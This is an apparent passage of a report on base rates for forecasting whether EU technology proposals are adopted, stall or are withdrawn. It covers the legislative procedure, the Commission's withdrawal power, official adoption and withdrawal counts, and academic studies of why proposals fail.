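# Base rates for forecasting how EU technology legislation changes or stalls

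## How EU laws are made and how proposals end

The European Union makes most of its technology laws by the ordinary legislative procedure. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a text. Two co-legislators must then agree on it: the directly elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where ministers from the 27 national governments sit. The EU adopted the AI Act of 2024 this way, as it did its rules on data protection and online platforms. Other proposals change substantially, wait for years or never become law. A forecaster can start from how often each of these outcomes occurred among earlier proposals. Counting them requires clear rules about what counts as an ending, and most of those rules come from the procedure itself.

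### One file from proposal to law

Officials call a proposal a file, from its publication to its end. One file has an unusually full public record because it ended in court, and the Court of Justice of the EU's judgment in *Council v Commission* (2015) gives its dates. On 4 July 2011 the Commission proposed a regulation on macro-financial assistance (loans and grants to countries outside the EU with short-term balance-of-payments trouble). Until then, Parliament and Council had passed a separate law for each country that needed help. The Commission wanted a standing framework that would let it make those decisions itself, and faster.

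Each proposal goes to both co-legislators at once. In Parliament, a committee takes charge and appoints one member, the rapporteur, to draft amendments. The committee votes, and the full Parliament (the plenary) then either votes too or lets the committee's text stand as the mandate for negotiation. On the assistance file, the plenary adopted the trade committee's report on 24 May 2012. Parliament wanted the Commission to decide by delegated act, which either co-legislator can block.

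In the Council, a working party of national officials goes through the text, then the member states' ambassadors, then the ministers. The Council often agrees a "general approach" before Parliament votes, to show Parliament its position. The ambassadors approved one on this file on 15 December 2011, and it kept the old system of one law per country. A Council position normally needs a qualified majority, which is at least 55% of member states (15 of 27) with at least 65% of the EU's population. The Council must be unanimous to amend a proposal against the Commission's will, but the Commission usually removes that requirement by changing its text to fit the compromise.

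The three institutions then meet in trilogues, closed negotiations to settle a common text. This file went through six between June 2012 and April 2013. If the trilogues succeed, Parliament adopts the agreed text, the Council approves it unchanged, and the law passes at first reading. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Adoption of OLP acts*, 86% of the proposals adopted in the 2019–2024 term passed at first reading. The other 14% passed at "early second reading", which usually means that the institutions reached a deal after Parliament's first vote and before its second. Parliament and the Council concluded 118 of 415 files without a trilogue in that term, up from 28 of 401 in the term before, because they used the urgent procedure more often and passed more purely technical consolidations of existing law.

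The Northern Ireland Assembly's *The EU law-making process* sets out the deadlines for proposals that miss an early deal. At second reading, each institution has three months, plus one more on request. If they still disagree, a conciliation committee must meet within six weeks (eight at most) and has six weeks to find a joint text, which both sides must then approve within another six. If either step fails, so does the proposal. Third readings had disappeared by the 2014–2019 term, so these deadlines now rarely matter. The first reading, where nearly all the work happens, has no time limit, so a proposal can legally stay there for a decade.

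The EU publishes an adopted law in its Official Journal. The law enters into force on the date given in its text or, if the text gives none, on the twentieth day after publication. Its duties bind from a separate date of application, often years later. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and most of its duties were due to apply two years after that. A regulation applies directly, but each member state must first write a directive into national law.

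### Where one government can stop a file

Tax laws, by contrast, need unanimity in the Council, and Parliament only gives an opinion. In 2018 the Commission proposed a 3% tax on certain revenues of large digital companies, but finance ministers gave up on it in 2019 because Denmark, Finland, Ireland and Sweden objected. Those four countries hold roughly 6% of the EU's population. They could not have blocked the tax under qualified majority voting, where blocking a proposal takes either 13 governments or at least four that together represent more than 35% of the population.

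Other tax proposals have also failed. According to the tax news service RegFollower, the Commission planned in its 2026 programme to withdraw its drafts on a financial transaction tax, on shell companies and on the tax bias towards debt. A reform of energy taxation, which Daily Baltic's *Commission scales back 2027 legislative plans* (2026) describes as stalled since 2021, is on the list of withdrawals for 2027. These cases are too few to give a failure rate, and they don't belong in a count used to forecast AI rules, because the AI Act rests on the EU's internal-market powers, where a qualified majority is enough.

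### The outcomes to keep apart

| Outcome | What has happened to the file |
|---|---|
| Adopted nearly unchanged | The co-legislators pass the Commission's text with small or technical edits. |
| Adopted after heavy amendment | They pass a law whose scope, duties or dates differ in substance from the proposal. |
| Still pending | The file is open and work on it continues. |
| Stalled | The file is open, but Parliament or Council has made no visible progress for a long time. |
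| Rejected | Parliament votes the text down, or the co-legislators fail to agree in conciliation. |
| Withdrawn | The Commission removes its proposal and offers nothing in its place. |
| Withdrawn and replaced | The Commission removes its proposal and brings a new one on the same subject. |
| Adopted and later postponed | The law passes, and a later law moves the date from which its duties apply. |

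A stalled file is legally still pending, and researchers can disagree about when it stopped moving. The same file can be both rejected and withdrawn. Parliament voted down a regulation on pesticide use in November 2023, but the file stayed formally open until the Commission withdrew it the following year, so it would appear in counts of both rejections and withdrawals. A law can be postponed only after it is adopted, and the postponement requires a new file, which can also fail. The AI omnibus, which postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties in 2026, was one such file.

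### The Commission's right to withdraw

The assistance proposal never reached a vote on an agreed text. At the fourth trilogue, on 30 January 2013, Parliament and Council agreed to keep a separate law for each grant of aid, which the Commission had set out to end. The Commission warned at the next two trilogues that it might withdraw the proposal. On 6 May the chairman of the ambassadors' committee asked it to reconsider because a deal looked very close. Two days later the Commission told both co-legislators by letter that it had withdrawn the proposal.

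The Council sued, supported by ten member states. The Treaties do not mention a power of withdrawal. They provide only that the Commission may alter its proposal "as long as the Council has not acted". The Council did not deny that some such power existed, but wanted to limit it to objective circumstances: a proposal that events had made pointless, a long lack of progress that suggested it would fail, or a strategy that all three institutions shared. It argued that any wider power would give the Commission a veto over laws that elected politicians had agreed.

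The Court dismissed the case on 14 April 2015. It held that the Commission decides whether to make a proposal and what to put in it, and that the power to withdraw follows from this. It also set limits:

- The Commission must act before the Council does.
- It must give Parliament and Council its grounds and, if someone challenges the withdrawal, back them with "cogent evidence or arguments".
- Where it objects to amendments, they must distort the proposal so badly that it can no longer achieve its purpose. Mere dislike of the outcome would amount to a veto, which the Commission does not have.
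- It must first take due account of the concerns that led the co-legislators to amend the text.

A withdrawal is also open to challenge in court, because it ends the legislative procedure and so stops Parliament and Council from legislating.

The legal scholar Peers (2015) thought the Commission's duty to give reasons for a withdrawal very easy to meet, since a warning in a trilogue or a Council working party is enough. The Commission's letter of 8 May 2013 gave no reasons beyond citing a Treaty article, but the Court accepted it because officials had explained the reasons in earlier meetings. It also did not matter that the withdrawal came on the day when, according to the Council, the deal was about to be finalised. The test of distortion is a more substantial limit, and the judges went through the proposal's stated aims one by one. The time limit for challenging a withdrawal is about two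 months, and European Law Blog's *Curtailing the Commission’s right to withdraw* (2015) pointed out that it was already too late to contest the withdrawal of a package of laws on the circular economy.

Since most laws now pass at first reading, the Commission can in practice threaten to withdraw a proposal almost until the final vote. Poptcheva (2015), in *The European Commission's right to withdraw a legislative proposal*, explains that the Commission can no longer withdraw once the Council has approved Parliament's first-reading position, and that at second and third reading the co-legislators work from their own positions instead of the Commission's text. In the 2013 case, the parties agreed that neither a general approach nor a trilogue deal counted as the Council "acting", so the Court did not have to rule on that point.

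The Commission takes even less legal risk when it withdraws a proposal that has merely stalled. The Council, which read the power to withdraw narrowly, accepted withdrawal for lack of progress, and Poptcheva cites a 1980s ruling that let the Commission drop a proposal it had come to think superfluous. Stalled or superfluous proposals are the kind found on most withdrawal lists. The Commission instead cited disagreement when, in 2025, it withdrew the AI Liability Directive, a proposal on proving fault when AI causes harm.

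### From the annex to the Official Journal

Most withdrawals start with the Commission's annual work programme, which usually comes out in autumn and sorts old proposals into groups in its annexes. In the European Commission's *Commission work programme 2026*, Annex III listed the pending proposals that it wanted to keep and Annex IV those it intended to withdraw. Proposals in Annex IV remain pending while Parliament's committees and the Council have time to object, which was up to six months for the tax files in the 2026 programme. The commissioners then take the formal decision together, and the file closes only when the Commission publishes a notice in the Official Journal listing the withdrawn proposals.

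Press reports tend to present proposed withdrawals as withdrawals. When the 2027 programme appeared on 4 November 2026, the headline in Bonini's *EU to continue its simplification efforts in 2027* (2026) was that the Commission was withdrawing 18 proposals. The wording in the European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026) is "we propose to withdraw". This difference can decide whether a forecast is right, because a proposal listed for withdrawal can still become law. An older withdrawal list on IPEX, a platform where national parliaments exchange EU documents, includes a 2014 proposal on organic farming, with a note that the Commission would withdraw and replace it unless the co-legislators agreed within six months. They took far longer, and the regulation still became law in 2018. The same list includes a proposal on farm payments that had lapsed automatically because the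 deadline for passing it had gone by.

The annex is customary but not legally required, and in 2013 a letter was enough to withdraw a proposal. Parliament has tried to make surprise withdrawals harder. Under a 2016 agreement among the three institutions, the Commission must give reasons for a withdrawal, consult the co-legislators and say what it plans to do next. Parliament and the Commission revised their Framework Agreement in 2026. The revised text, in the annex to the European Parliament's *Report on the revision of the Framework Agreement* (2026), requires the Commission to give a detailed explanation before it withdraws a proposal on which Parliament has taken a first-reading position. The responsible commissioner must also come and discuss any planned withdrawal if a committee asks. These rules give Parliament time to respond and grounds to object, but no power to block a withdrawal.

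### After a European election

Unlike bills in many countries, EU proposals do not lapse when parliament's term ends, because the Treaties contain no such rule. However, Parliament's own unfinished work on them does. Under Rule 250 of Parliament's Rules of Procedure, any procedure on which the plenary has not taken its final decision lapses after the last sitting before the election, unless the Conference of Presidents (Parliament's president and the leaders of its political groups) decides to resume it (Grošek, 2024, *Unfinished business from the ninth term*). Before that decision, committees report which files they want to continue.

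After an election, Parliament wants to continue nearly all unfinished files. In October 2019 its Conference of Presidents resumed 37 files under the ordinary legislative procedure that had no first-reading position and 71 files under various procedures, and listed 83 more on which the plenary had already voted. It asked the Commission to withdraw 12. On 1 July 2024, after the next election, 174 ordinary files were open, about 60 of them at an early stage. The Council of the EU's *European Parliament* (2024) reproduces the letter with Parliament's decisions on these, which the Council received on 6 November. The files to resume included the e-privacy regulation of 2017, the AI Liability Directive and a proposal from 2004 on trade with the northern part of Cyprus. Parliament invited the Commission to withdraw 15 files, including 11 under the ordinary procedure.

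An election therefore delays a proposal by several months but seldom ends it directly. The larger risk is withdrawal by the new Commission that takes office after each election. Under the Framework Agreement, the new Commission reviews every pending proposal to confirm or withdraw it, and must take Parliament's views into account. For example, Parliament chose to resume work on the AI Liability Directive in November 2024, but the Commission withdrew it the next year.

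### Base rate, reference class and censoring

A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in a defined set of past cases. If a train ran late on 12 of the last 60 mornings, the base rate is 20%, which is a sensible first guess at the chance that it will be late tomorrow, before considering the weather.

A reference class is the set of past cases a forecast is based on, and the choice of class can change the answer. Suppose a couple want to know how long their new kitchen will take. Their builder has done thirty kitchens, most in four weeks, but the six in houses as old as theirs took nine weeks. The full thirty provide more cases, but the six are more similar to the couple's job. Neither class is simply correct, so a careful forecaster would look at both.

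Censoring arises when some cases have not finished yet. Suppose a caretaker fits 100 light bulbs and checks them a year later, when 30 have failed after an average of five months. The other 70 are still burning, so each has lasted at least twelve months, and a sound estimate of how long bulbs last has to use that fact. Averaging only the 30 failures would make the estimate too low, and counting the other 70 as bulbs that never fail would make it too high.

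## Official counts of adoption, delay and withdrawal

After each five-year term, the European Parliament publishes figures on what became of the EU's legislative proposals. The latest, in its *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure*, cover July 2019 to July 2024. In that time the Commission made 468 proposals under the ordinary legislative procedure. Parliament and the Council signed 415 files into law, the Commission withdrew 43, and the plenary voted down two. About 120 unfinished files passed to the next Parliament.

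The 415 laws adopted equal 89% of the 468 proposals, but this is not a success rate. Many of the laws were proposed before 2019, and 130 of the proposals date from 2023 and had at most eighteen months to get through. Counting the files that entered and left the system is safer. The new Parliament inherited 130 files in 2019 and the Commission added 468, for a total of 598. Adoption and withdrawal removed 458, so 140 should have remained. Parliament expected to hand on only 121, made up of 70 unfinished files and 51 on which it had taken a first-reading position without a deal. The other 19 are probably laws that the institutions agreed late in the term but had not yet signed. Unsigned laws may also explain the higher count of 174 open files on 1 July 2024. The European Parliament's *Pending draft legislation at the end of 9th term*, a press note on the position in late April 2024, gives 119.

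The term was also unusual. Brexit prompted 24 of the proposals, the pandemic 35 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine 32, which together make nearly a fifth of the total. Parliament rushed many of these through, so the figures probably flatter the ordinary proposal. Over a longer period, though, the number of new laws has been fairly steady, while the stage at which they pass has changed a great deal:

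| Parliament | Laws signed | First reading | Early second reading | Second reading | Third reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2004 | 405 | 28% | 25% | 25% | 22% |
| 2004–2009 | 447 | 72% | 10% | 13% | 5% |
| 2009–2014 | 495 | 85% | 8% | 5% | 2% |
| 2014–2019 | 401 | 89% | 10% | 1% | – |
| 2019–2024 | 415 | 86% | 14% | – | – |

### The files inherited in 2019

In October 2019, Parliament's leaders reviewed the 130 files inherited from the previous term. They restarted three from scratch and asked the Commission to withdraw only ten (8%). The previous plenary had already voted on three of those ten.

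By mid-2024 the Commission had acted on eight of the ten requests. It had kept a 2011 proposal on public access to EU documents and a 2015 proposal to let countries ban genetically modified food and feed, but it withdrew both in October 2025, six years after Parliament had asked. A request from Parliament therefore predicts withdrawal well, but not when it will happen.

### Rejections and broken deals

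Outright rejections are very rare, at about one for every 200 adoptions (2 against 415). The plenary voted down only the pesticides regulation of 2023 and a proposal on fishing in the southern Indian Ocean. It rejected the fishing proposal because it objected to how the text divided powers between the institutions.

A deal in trilogue nearly always becomes law. Parliament complained of a "worrying number" of late cases in which the governments' ambassadors or ministers hesitated over a text that their negotiators had accepted. It named five that still became law, including rules for people who work through digital platforms and a law on companies' duties towards their suppliers. A trade measure for Ukraine was delayed by three more weeks of talks, while the first deal on a plan for bluefin tuna collapsed in November 2020 and the plan passed only in September 2023.

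One provisional deal failed completely. In 2016, the Commission proposed a reform of social security for people who move between EU countries. Negotiators agreed on a text in March 2019 and another in December 2021, but the ambassadors refused both, and the reform was still on the Commission's pending list in October 2025. Since 297 files became law after trilogues in the term, about one in 300 provisional deals fails completely. A deal is several times more likely to need renegotiating.

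### How long adoption took

Parliament measures duration from the date of the Commission's proposal to the day the two co-legislators sign the law.

| Files signed in 2019–2024 | Average duration |
|---|---|
| All | 20 months |
| All except urgent files | 24 months |
| First reading | 17 months |
| First reading except urgent files | 20 months |
| Early second reading | 39 months |
| Urgent files | 1.7 months |

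These averages are consistent if roughly 60 to 75 of the 415 laws went through the urgent procedure, enough to lower the overall average by four months. For an ordinary proposal, 24 months is the better starting point, because the 20-month figure applies only to files that pass at first reading, and nobody can know on the day of the proposal whether a file will.

The 39-month figure covers only early second readings, because no file in the term went through a full second reading. Most of these files straddled the 2019 election, so the wait includes the election and the change of Commission. Many were spending programmes for the EU's 2021–2027 budget, which the Commission proposed in 2018 and national leaders settled only in 2020. Parliament attributes the 60 early second readings "almost exclusively" to that budget, but counts only 28 in its chapter on the budget.

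All of these averages cover only finished files, so they have the censoring problem. They exclude the social security reform, which has been open for ten years, but include a law on women on company boards because the Council unblocked it in 2022 after a decade.

Parliament also adopted more laws in the second half of each of its last two full terms than in the first. In its mid-term report on the 2019–2024 term, it counted 176 laws adopted by the end of 2021, 24 more than in the first half of the previous term. These were 42% of the laws adopted in 2019–2024, while the first half of 2014–2019 accounted for 38% of that term's laws. The current Parliament reaches its midpoint at the end of December 2026, so a comparable count can't appear before 2027. If it follows the same pattern, it has yet to adopt well over half of its laws.

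### The yearly withdrawal lists

The Commission made most of its 43 withdrawals in 2019–2024 in batches, through its annual lists. The biggest recent lists each date from a new Commission's first full year.

| List | Proposals | Under the ordinary procedure | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 73 | – | Withdrawn |
| 2025 programme (February 2025) | 37 | 25 | Commission withdrew 32 in October 2025, 21 of them ordinary |
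| 2026 programme (October 2025) | 25 | 7 | Withdrawal planned within six months |
| 2027 programme (November 2026) | 18 | – | Proposed, not yet final |

The headline numbers are a poor guide to the ordinary legislative procedure, in which Parliament and the Council legislate jointly. Of the 25 entries for 2026, 18 fall outside it because they concern taxes, the EU's own revenue, international agreements and similar matters. Three of the 25 are only amended versions of other entries. The seven ordinary files are small, such as a forest monitoring law, rules for cross-border associations and a recast of the EU's controls on rough diamonds.

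The 2025 list is the best documented from start to finish. The Commission announced it on 11 February. According to the Council of the EU's *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025), the commissioners approved the withdrawals on 16 July and published them in the Official Journal on 6 October. Agence Europe reported them on 8 October in *European Commission officially withdraws 32 legislative proposals* (2025). The decision came 155 days after the announcement, and publication came after 237 days, or nearly eight months. The Commission had promised to withdraw the proposals within six months, and it met that deadline only if the decision counts as the withdrawal. A forecasting question about whether a file "will be withdrawn by August" therefore needs a definition of withdrawal, either the decision or its publication. At the same pace, the commissioners would decide on the November 2026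 list in early April 2027 and publish the result at the end of June.

The final withdrawal list left out five of the 37 proposals, but the European Commission put only two of those five back among its pending proposals in the 2026 programme. One is a 2011 proposal for a regulation on airport take-off and landing slots, and the other is a 2008 proposal for a directive against discrimination on grounds such as religion, age and disability.

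The other three were no longer on the pending list by then. The Commission had said it would replace its 2018 proposal on returning migrants who stay illegally, and it proposed the replacement in March 2025. It had also planned a new version of the Indian Ocean fishing rules that Parliament had rejected. The third proposal would have moved money between EU programmes. The Commission thought most of this was possible without a new law, and in September 2025 it separately proposed a law for the rest, which concerned a fund for countries hit by Brexit.

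Of the 25 listed files under the ordinary procedure, 21 ended within eight months, three were replaced by other plans, and one, on airport slots, stayed open. A listed file therefore has roughly a one in 25 chance of still being open a year later. That estimate comes from a single year, and the organic farming proposal of 2014 was an exception.

Proposals on the pending list are much less secure than they seem. At least seven of the proposals that the Commission marked for withdrawal in October 2025 had been on its list of proposals to keep in February. The same happened to the energy tax reform and the Green Claims Directive, which would have made companies back up environmental claims. Both were pending in October 2025. A year later, the energy tax reform was among the 18 proposals that Bonini reported, and the Austrian chamber of commerce, WKÖ (2026), welcomed the end of the Green Claims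 Directive and of a regulation on late payments. The Commission justified the new list by saying that the proposals had "failed to secure sufficient support" in Parliament and the Council.

The Commission listed 123 pending entries and 37 planned withdrawals in its 2025 programme, and 111 and 25 in its key figures for 2026. Withdrawals therefore made up 23% of the combined total in 2025 and 18% in 2026. The true share of proposals is lower, because one pending entry often covers several linked texts, and it is much lower for ordinary files in the 2026 list.

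### The withdrawal rate, step by step

The simplest withdrawal rate uses the files that closed in the 2019–2024 term. The 415 adoptions and 43 withdrawals make 458 closed files, so the rate is 9.4%.

Many of those adoptions were never in doubt, especially the 118 mostly urgent or technical files that passed without a trilogue. Excluding those 118 leaves 340 closed files, and 43 of 340 is 12.6%.

This second figure removes the routine files from the adoptions but leaves any routine files among the withdrawals. The European Commission's *Anhang zum Arbeitsprogramm der Europäischen Kommission für 2025* (2025), the annexes to that year's work programme, lists 37 proposals the Commission planned to withdraw, 15 because they were obsolete and 22 because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Of the 21 ordinary files it then withdrew, six were obsolete. Other laws had already absorbed the content of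 five, and the sixth was a consolidation of existing rules that the Commission meant to redo. If the 43 earlier withdrawals had the same mix, about 31 of them were real failures. Adding the 297 laws that needed a trilogue gives a failure rate of 31 out of 328, or 9.5%.

These percentages don't measure the chance that a new proposal will fail, partly because the files come from many years. The 21 ordinary proposals withdrawn in October 2025 date from twelve different years between 2011 and 2024, and more than half are from 2018 or earlier. A rate for 2019–2024 therefore mixes the failures of old proposals with the successes of much newer ones.

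The withdrawal rate also depends on when the Commission withdraws pending files. Those 21 files were all open before the 2024 election. If the Commission had withdrawn them then, the term would have ended with 64 withdrawals among 479 closed files, a rate of 13.4% instead of 9.4%, even though every proposal would have had the same outcome.

Including pending files makes the possible range much wider. If all 119 files left over in April 2024 eventually became law, the rate would fall to 43 of 577, or 7.5%. If the Commission withdrew all of them, it would rise to 162 of 577, or 28%. Both extremes are unrealistic, but a forecaster can't determine from the closed files alone where the true rate lies between them.

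| Calculation | Sum | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn, as a share of closed files | 43 of 458 | 9.4% |
| Without files adopted without a trilogue | 43 of 340 | 12.6% |
| Also without obsolete withdrawals (estimate) | 31 of 328 | 9.5% |
| With the 21 withdrawals of October 2025 | 64 of 479 | 13.4% |
| If all 119 pending files became law | 43 of 577 | 7.5% |
| If all 119 pending files failed | 162 of 577 | 28% |

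### Following the proposals of one year

The solution is to follow every proposal from a single year to its end. Parliament's Legislative Observatory, a free public database with an entry for every procedure, makes this possible. Each file has a reference, such as 2022/0303(COD) for the AI Liability Directive. The first part is the year, the second is a serial number, and COD stands for the ordinary legislative procedure. Tax proposals, which should stay out of the count, usually have the letters CNS.

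A count for one year would go like this:

1. Choose a year at least five or six years back, so that most files have had time to finish, and search for every COD file with that year in its reference.
2. For each file, write down the date of the proposal, the date on which it ended and how it ended. Leave the end date empty if the file is still open.
3. Mark the consolidations and the urgent measures, so as to work out the rates with and without them.
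4. For each withdrawn file, check whether another law took over its content or a new proposal replaced it.
5. Work out the share adopted, withdrawn and still open at each age, for instance after two, four and six years.

A letter after a file's serial number means that the co-legislators split the proposal. In 2016, for example, the Commission proposed to update the procedures in many old laws at once. Parliament and the Council agreed on 64 of those laws and passed that part. The Commission withdrew the rest, 2016/0400B, in 2025, so the proposal ended as both a law and a withdrawal. Counts need a rule for labelling split files, but which label they use matters little as long as the rule is the same for every file.

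Parliament's own report comes close to such a count for one group of proposals, the 47 that the Commission made for the spending programmes of the 2021–2027 budget, nearly all of them between 2018 and 2020. By mid-2024, 41 had become law and the Commission had withdrawn four. A fifth was stuck, and the Commission withdrew it in October 2025. The remaining proposal was not an ordinary file. Five failures in 47 is 11%, which is surprisingly high for programmes that the EU has to renew every seven years.

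The Commission's lists also allow a rough version for 2022, when it made 108 proposals under the ordinary procedure. This is where they stood in October 2025, about three to four years later:

| Position in October 2025 | Proposals from 2022 |
|---|---|
| Withdrawn, with the content already in another law | 2 |
| Withdrawn outright (pesticides, AI liability) | 2 |
| Off both lists, with a replacement planned (Indian Ocean fishing) | 1 |
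| Still pending | 5 |
| Off both lists, in nearly all cases because they had passed | 98 |

The Commission had withdrawn four of the 108, or 3.7%. If the five pending files and the fishing proposal also fail, the figure will reach 9.3%. A search of the Observatory could raise both numbers, because the Commission sometimes withdraws a proposal between its yearly lists, as it did with the pesticides regulation in May 2024. The 2022 proposals also included emergency measures for Ukraine, which passed quickly and with little dispute, so the risk for a contested proposal from that year was higher than 3.7%. The five files still open, which include the disputed regulation on child sexual abuse material online, are the kind the Commission tends to withdraw late.

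## Studies of why proposals fail or are withdrawn

About one in ten closed files ends in withdrawal, and political scientists disagree about why. Some see withdrawal as housekeeping, with the Commission clearing away outdated proposals. Others see it as failure, because the Commission misjudged what Parliament and the Council would accept. In the most recent account, the Commission also withdraws proposals in response to public opinion and national governments. Each account links withdrawal to something a forecaster can observe, such as a proposal's age, its subject or a change of government since the Commission made it.

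### Three explanations

Ponzano, Hermanin and Corona (2012), in *The Power of Initiative of the European Commission*, compared the "innovative" proposals that four Commissions made two years into office, in 1991, 1997, 2002 and 2007. They found that conflict over such proposals fell as codecision, the older name for the ordinary legislative procedure, spread to more subjects. They dated the last "political withdrawal" to 1994 and held that the Commission had since withdrawn only proposals that were obsolete or had no prospect of adoption. Ponzano worked for the Commission from 1971 to 2009, so he knew its practice first-hand. But the Commission made another political withdrawal in May 2013, about a year after publication, when it withdrew the macro-financial assistance proposal in the middle of trilogues because it objected to the co-legislators' changes.

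Ponzano and colleagues also explained that there had been so little conflict because the Commission had begun to draft with the co-legislators' positions in mind and to leave out aims they were likely to oppose. The researchers put the share of proposals that began on the Commission's own initiative at only around 5%. Many disputed ideas therefore never became proposals, so counts of withdrawals leave them out.

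Boranbay-Akan, König and Osnabrügge (2017) studied why proposals fail, treating the Commission's withdrawals between 1993 and 2009 as legislative failures. They argued that the Commission would rarely propose a law it expected to fail, so failures must come from what it did not know at the time. For instance, national elections can replace the governments that the Commission had in mind when it drafted the text.

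Their other main predictor is the gridlock interval. Suppose the governments and members of Parliament stand in a line from left to right. A new law needs the support of the median member of Parliament and of the two governments, one on each side, whose votes complete a qualified majority. The gridlock interval is the part of the line between the outermost two of these three. If the existing law lies inside it, any change makes at least one of the three worse off, so the proposal fails. The wider the interval, the more proposals should fail.

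Gridlock may also reduce the number of proposals. In *Strategic Agenda-Setting and Legislative Gridlock in the European Union*, Osnabrügge expected the Commission to take longer to propose a reform when gridlock is greater. If it does, the reforms least likely to pass never appear among the proposals, and a study of proposals will underestimate the effect of gridlock.

Reh, Bressanelli and Koop (2020), in *Responsive Withdrawal*, added a political explanation. The Commission wants to protect its powers, so it may drop proposals to show restraint when the public turns against the EU. It also wants to solve problems that voters care about, so it may keep a well-known proposal despite strong opposition.

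### A test on 1,288 files

Reh and colleagues tested all three accounts on the same data. They collected all 1,288 ordinary files open at any point between October 2006 and June 2018, whether concluded, withdrawn, rejected or still pending at the end. They divided each file's life into years, for a total of 3,681 file-years, and recorded whether the Commission's work programme for that year listed the file for withdrawal. The work programmes listed files 151 times, or in 4.1% of file-years. Only two files were listed more than once, so the Commission listed about 149 files, or 11.6% of the total.

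The analysis used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome while holding the other factors constant. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio of 2 means a factor doubles the odds. Because the outcome here is rare, doubling its odds nearly doubles its chance.

Their political hypotheses held:

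- **Euroscepticism.** Each extra percentage point of people who told the EU's Eurobarometer survey that their country's membership was "a bad thing" raised the odds of a listing by 35%.
- **Core state powers.** Files on economic governance, the EU budget, asylum or migration had 2.35 times the odds of other files. At the average rate, that raises the yearly chance from 4% to about 9%. Reh and colleagues had stated two opposite hypotheses here, and the data supported the one that predicted more withdrawals.
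- **Press coverage.** Files that newspapers in four languages covered more were less likely to be listed. Each step on a logarithmic scale of coverage roughly halved the odds.

The 2018 proposal to end the twice-yearly clock change fits the finding on coverage. It was old and stuck in the Council. Agence Europe's *Work programme for 2025 focused on simplifying EU rules* reported that a draft listed it among 28 proposals the Commission was considering withdrawing. The final programme listed 37 proposals for withdrawal, but Euronews (2025) reported that the clock change was under discussion again.

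The evidence for the misjudgement account was weaker. A wider gridlock interval was associated with more listings, but the estimate was so uncertain that the data are also compatible with no effect. National elections had no reliable effect, and the direction of the estimate changed between versions of the model. This is a weaker result than Boranbay-Akan and colleagues found for the earlier period, but unlike the earlier study, Reh and colleagues counted elections in every member state and studied announcements instead of completed withdrawals.

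Proposals that only recast or consolidated existing law did best, and their odds of success were about twice those of proposals with new substance. Longer and more complex proposals were also less likely to fail. A proposal's age and the Commission's calendar mattered most. The model reached 0.24 on the study's main measure of fit, which runs from 0 to 1, using only these two factors and the identity of the Commission. Adding all the other variables, including political ones, raised this to 0.30.

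### Age and the Commission's calendar

The simplest of their models can be turned into a yearly chance of being listed for withdrawal. For a file under the Juncker Commission (2014–2019), the most recent in the data, the logarithm of the odds is:

−6.47 + 1.00 + 0.57 × (year on the agenda) + 1.25 if it is the first or last year of the Commission's term

For a file in its fifth year during a Commission's first year, the sum is −1.37. That means odds of 0.25 and a chance of 20%. The same calculation for other ages gives:

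| Year on the agenda | Middle years of a term | First or last year of a term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 2.3% | 7.5% |
| 5 | 7% | 20% |
| 7 | 19% | 44% |
| 9 | 42% | 71% |

These chances apply only to files that are still open at that age. Most proposals become law within two or three years and never reach the lower rows. Those rows are therefore based on few files, and they assume that every extra year multiplies the odds by the same factor. The 2011 airport slots proposal shows why they should not be read too literally, because the Commission listed it for withdrawal in February 2025 and then kept it.

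A proposal's age probably doesn't cause its withdrawal. Easy proposals pass sooner, so those still pending after a long time are mostly ones that the Parliament or the Council has refused to advance. A forecaster can still use age as a sign of such obstacles, but survival models, which track adoption and withdrawal together, use the same information more fully.

### A list of 250 withdrawals

*List of Withdrawn Proposals* (Palomo Hernández, 2022) covers only proposals that were withdrawn. Parliament's Legislative Observatory marked 261 ordinary proposals as withdrawn or lapsed. Palomo Hernández removed 11 that had lapsed without any decision by the Commission, which left 250 withdrawals between 1994 and 2020. The dataset classifies each one by type of procedure or instrument, policy area, years from proposal to withdrawal, and the reaction of Parliament and the Council. These reactions help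 distinguish routine withdrawals from political ones, since the co-legislators have little reason to protest when the Commission removes an obsolete text.

The 250 withdrawals come to about nine a year, close to the pace of the 2019–2024 term, which had 43 in five years. Parliament and the Council signed 1,748 ordinary laws between 1999 and 2019. If all 250 withdrawals had fallen in those twenty years, they would make up 12.5% of closed files. Some came earlier or later, so the long-run rate was below 12.5%, which is consistent with the 9.4% for 2019–2024.

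Some withdrawals in the 1990s and 2000s had a legal cause that no longer applies. Reh and colleagues explain that earlier treaty changes automatically moved pending proposals into codecision, and that the Commission later withdrew many of them. After the Lisbon Treaty took effect in 2009, the Commission had to either withdraw such proposals under their old procedure or propose them again.

A list of withdrawals can't show what predicts withdrawal, because it leaves out the proposals that survived. For example, the median ordinary file in the Commission's Official Journal notice of the 2025 withdrawals dates from 2018, so it was about seven years old. That would be little evidence that older files are more likely to be withdrawn if most pending files were just as old. Testing whether age matters requires a dataset that includes the survivors, as Reh and colleagues' does.

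### Early objections from national parliaments

Age doesn't help in forecasting the fate of a new proposal. The earliest formal sign of trouble is a reasoned opinion, which a national parliament can issue within eight weeks of receiving a proposal to argue that the EU should leave the matter to its member states. Each country's parliament has two votes. If objections reach a third of all votes, they trigger a "yellow card", and the Commission must review the proposal and decide whether to keep, amend or withdraw it.

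After the first yellow card, in 2012, the Commission withdrew Monti II, a proposal on the right to strike (Greens/EFA, *Greens welcome Commission's withdrawal of flawed 'Monti II' legislative proposal*). But Monti II needed unanimity in the Council, so a single government could have blocked it anyway. The next two yellow cards, against a European public prosecutor in 2013 and new rules on workers posted abroad in 2016, did not stop either law.

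Reasoned opinions usually fall well short of the number needed for a yellow card. Van Gruisen and Huysmans (2020) found that governments were five times more likely to oppose a proposal in the Council if their own parliament had issued a reasoned opinion on it. An opinion is therefore a good predictor of that government's vote, but it is a poor predictor of whether the proposal will pass, because a qualified majority can outvote a few opponents.

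*Understanding EU Legislative Development Beyond Early Indicators* (Siltberg Almlöf and Utter, 2026), a degree project at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, scores 14 EU proposals about transport and logistics on five signs of conflict: governments' first reactions, cost to industry, political attention, legal complexity and lobbying. It then follows three cases in detail.

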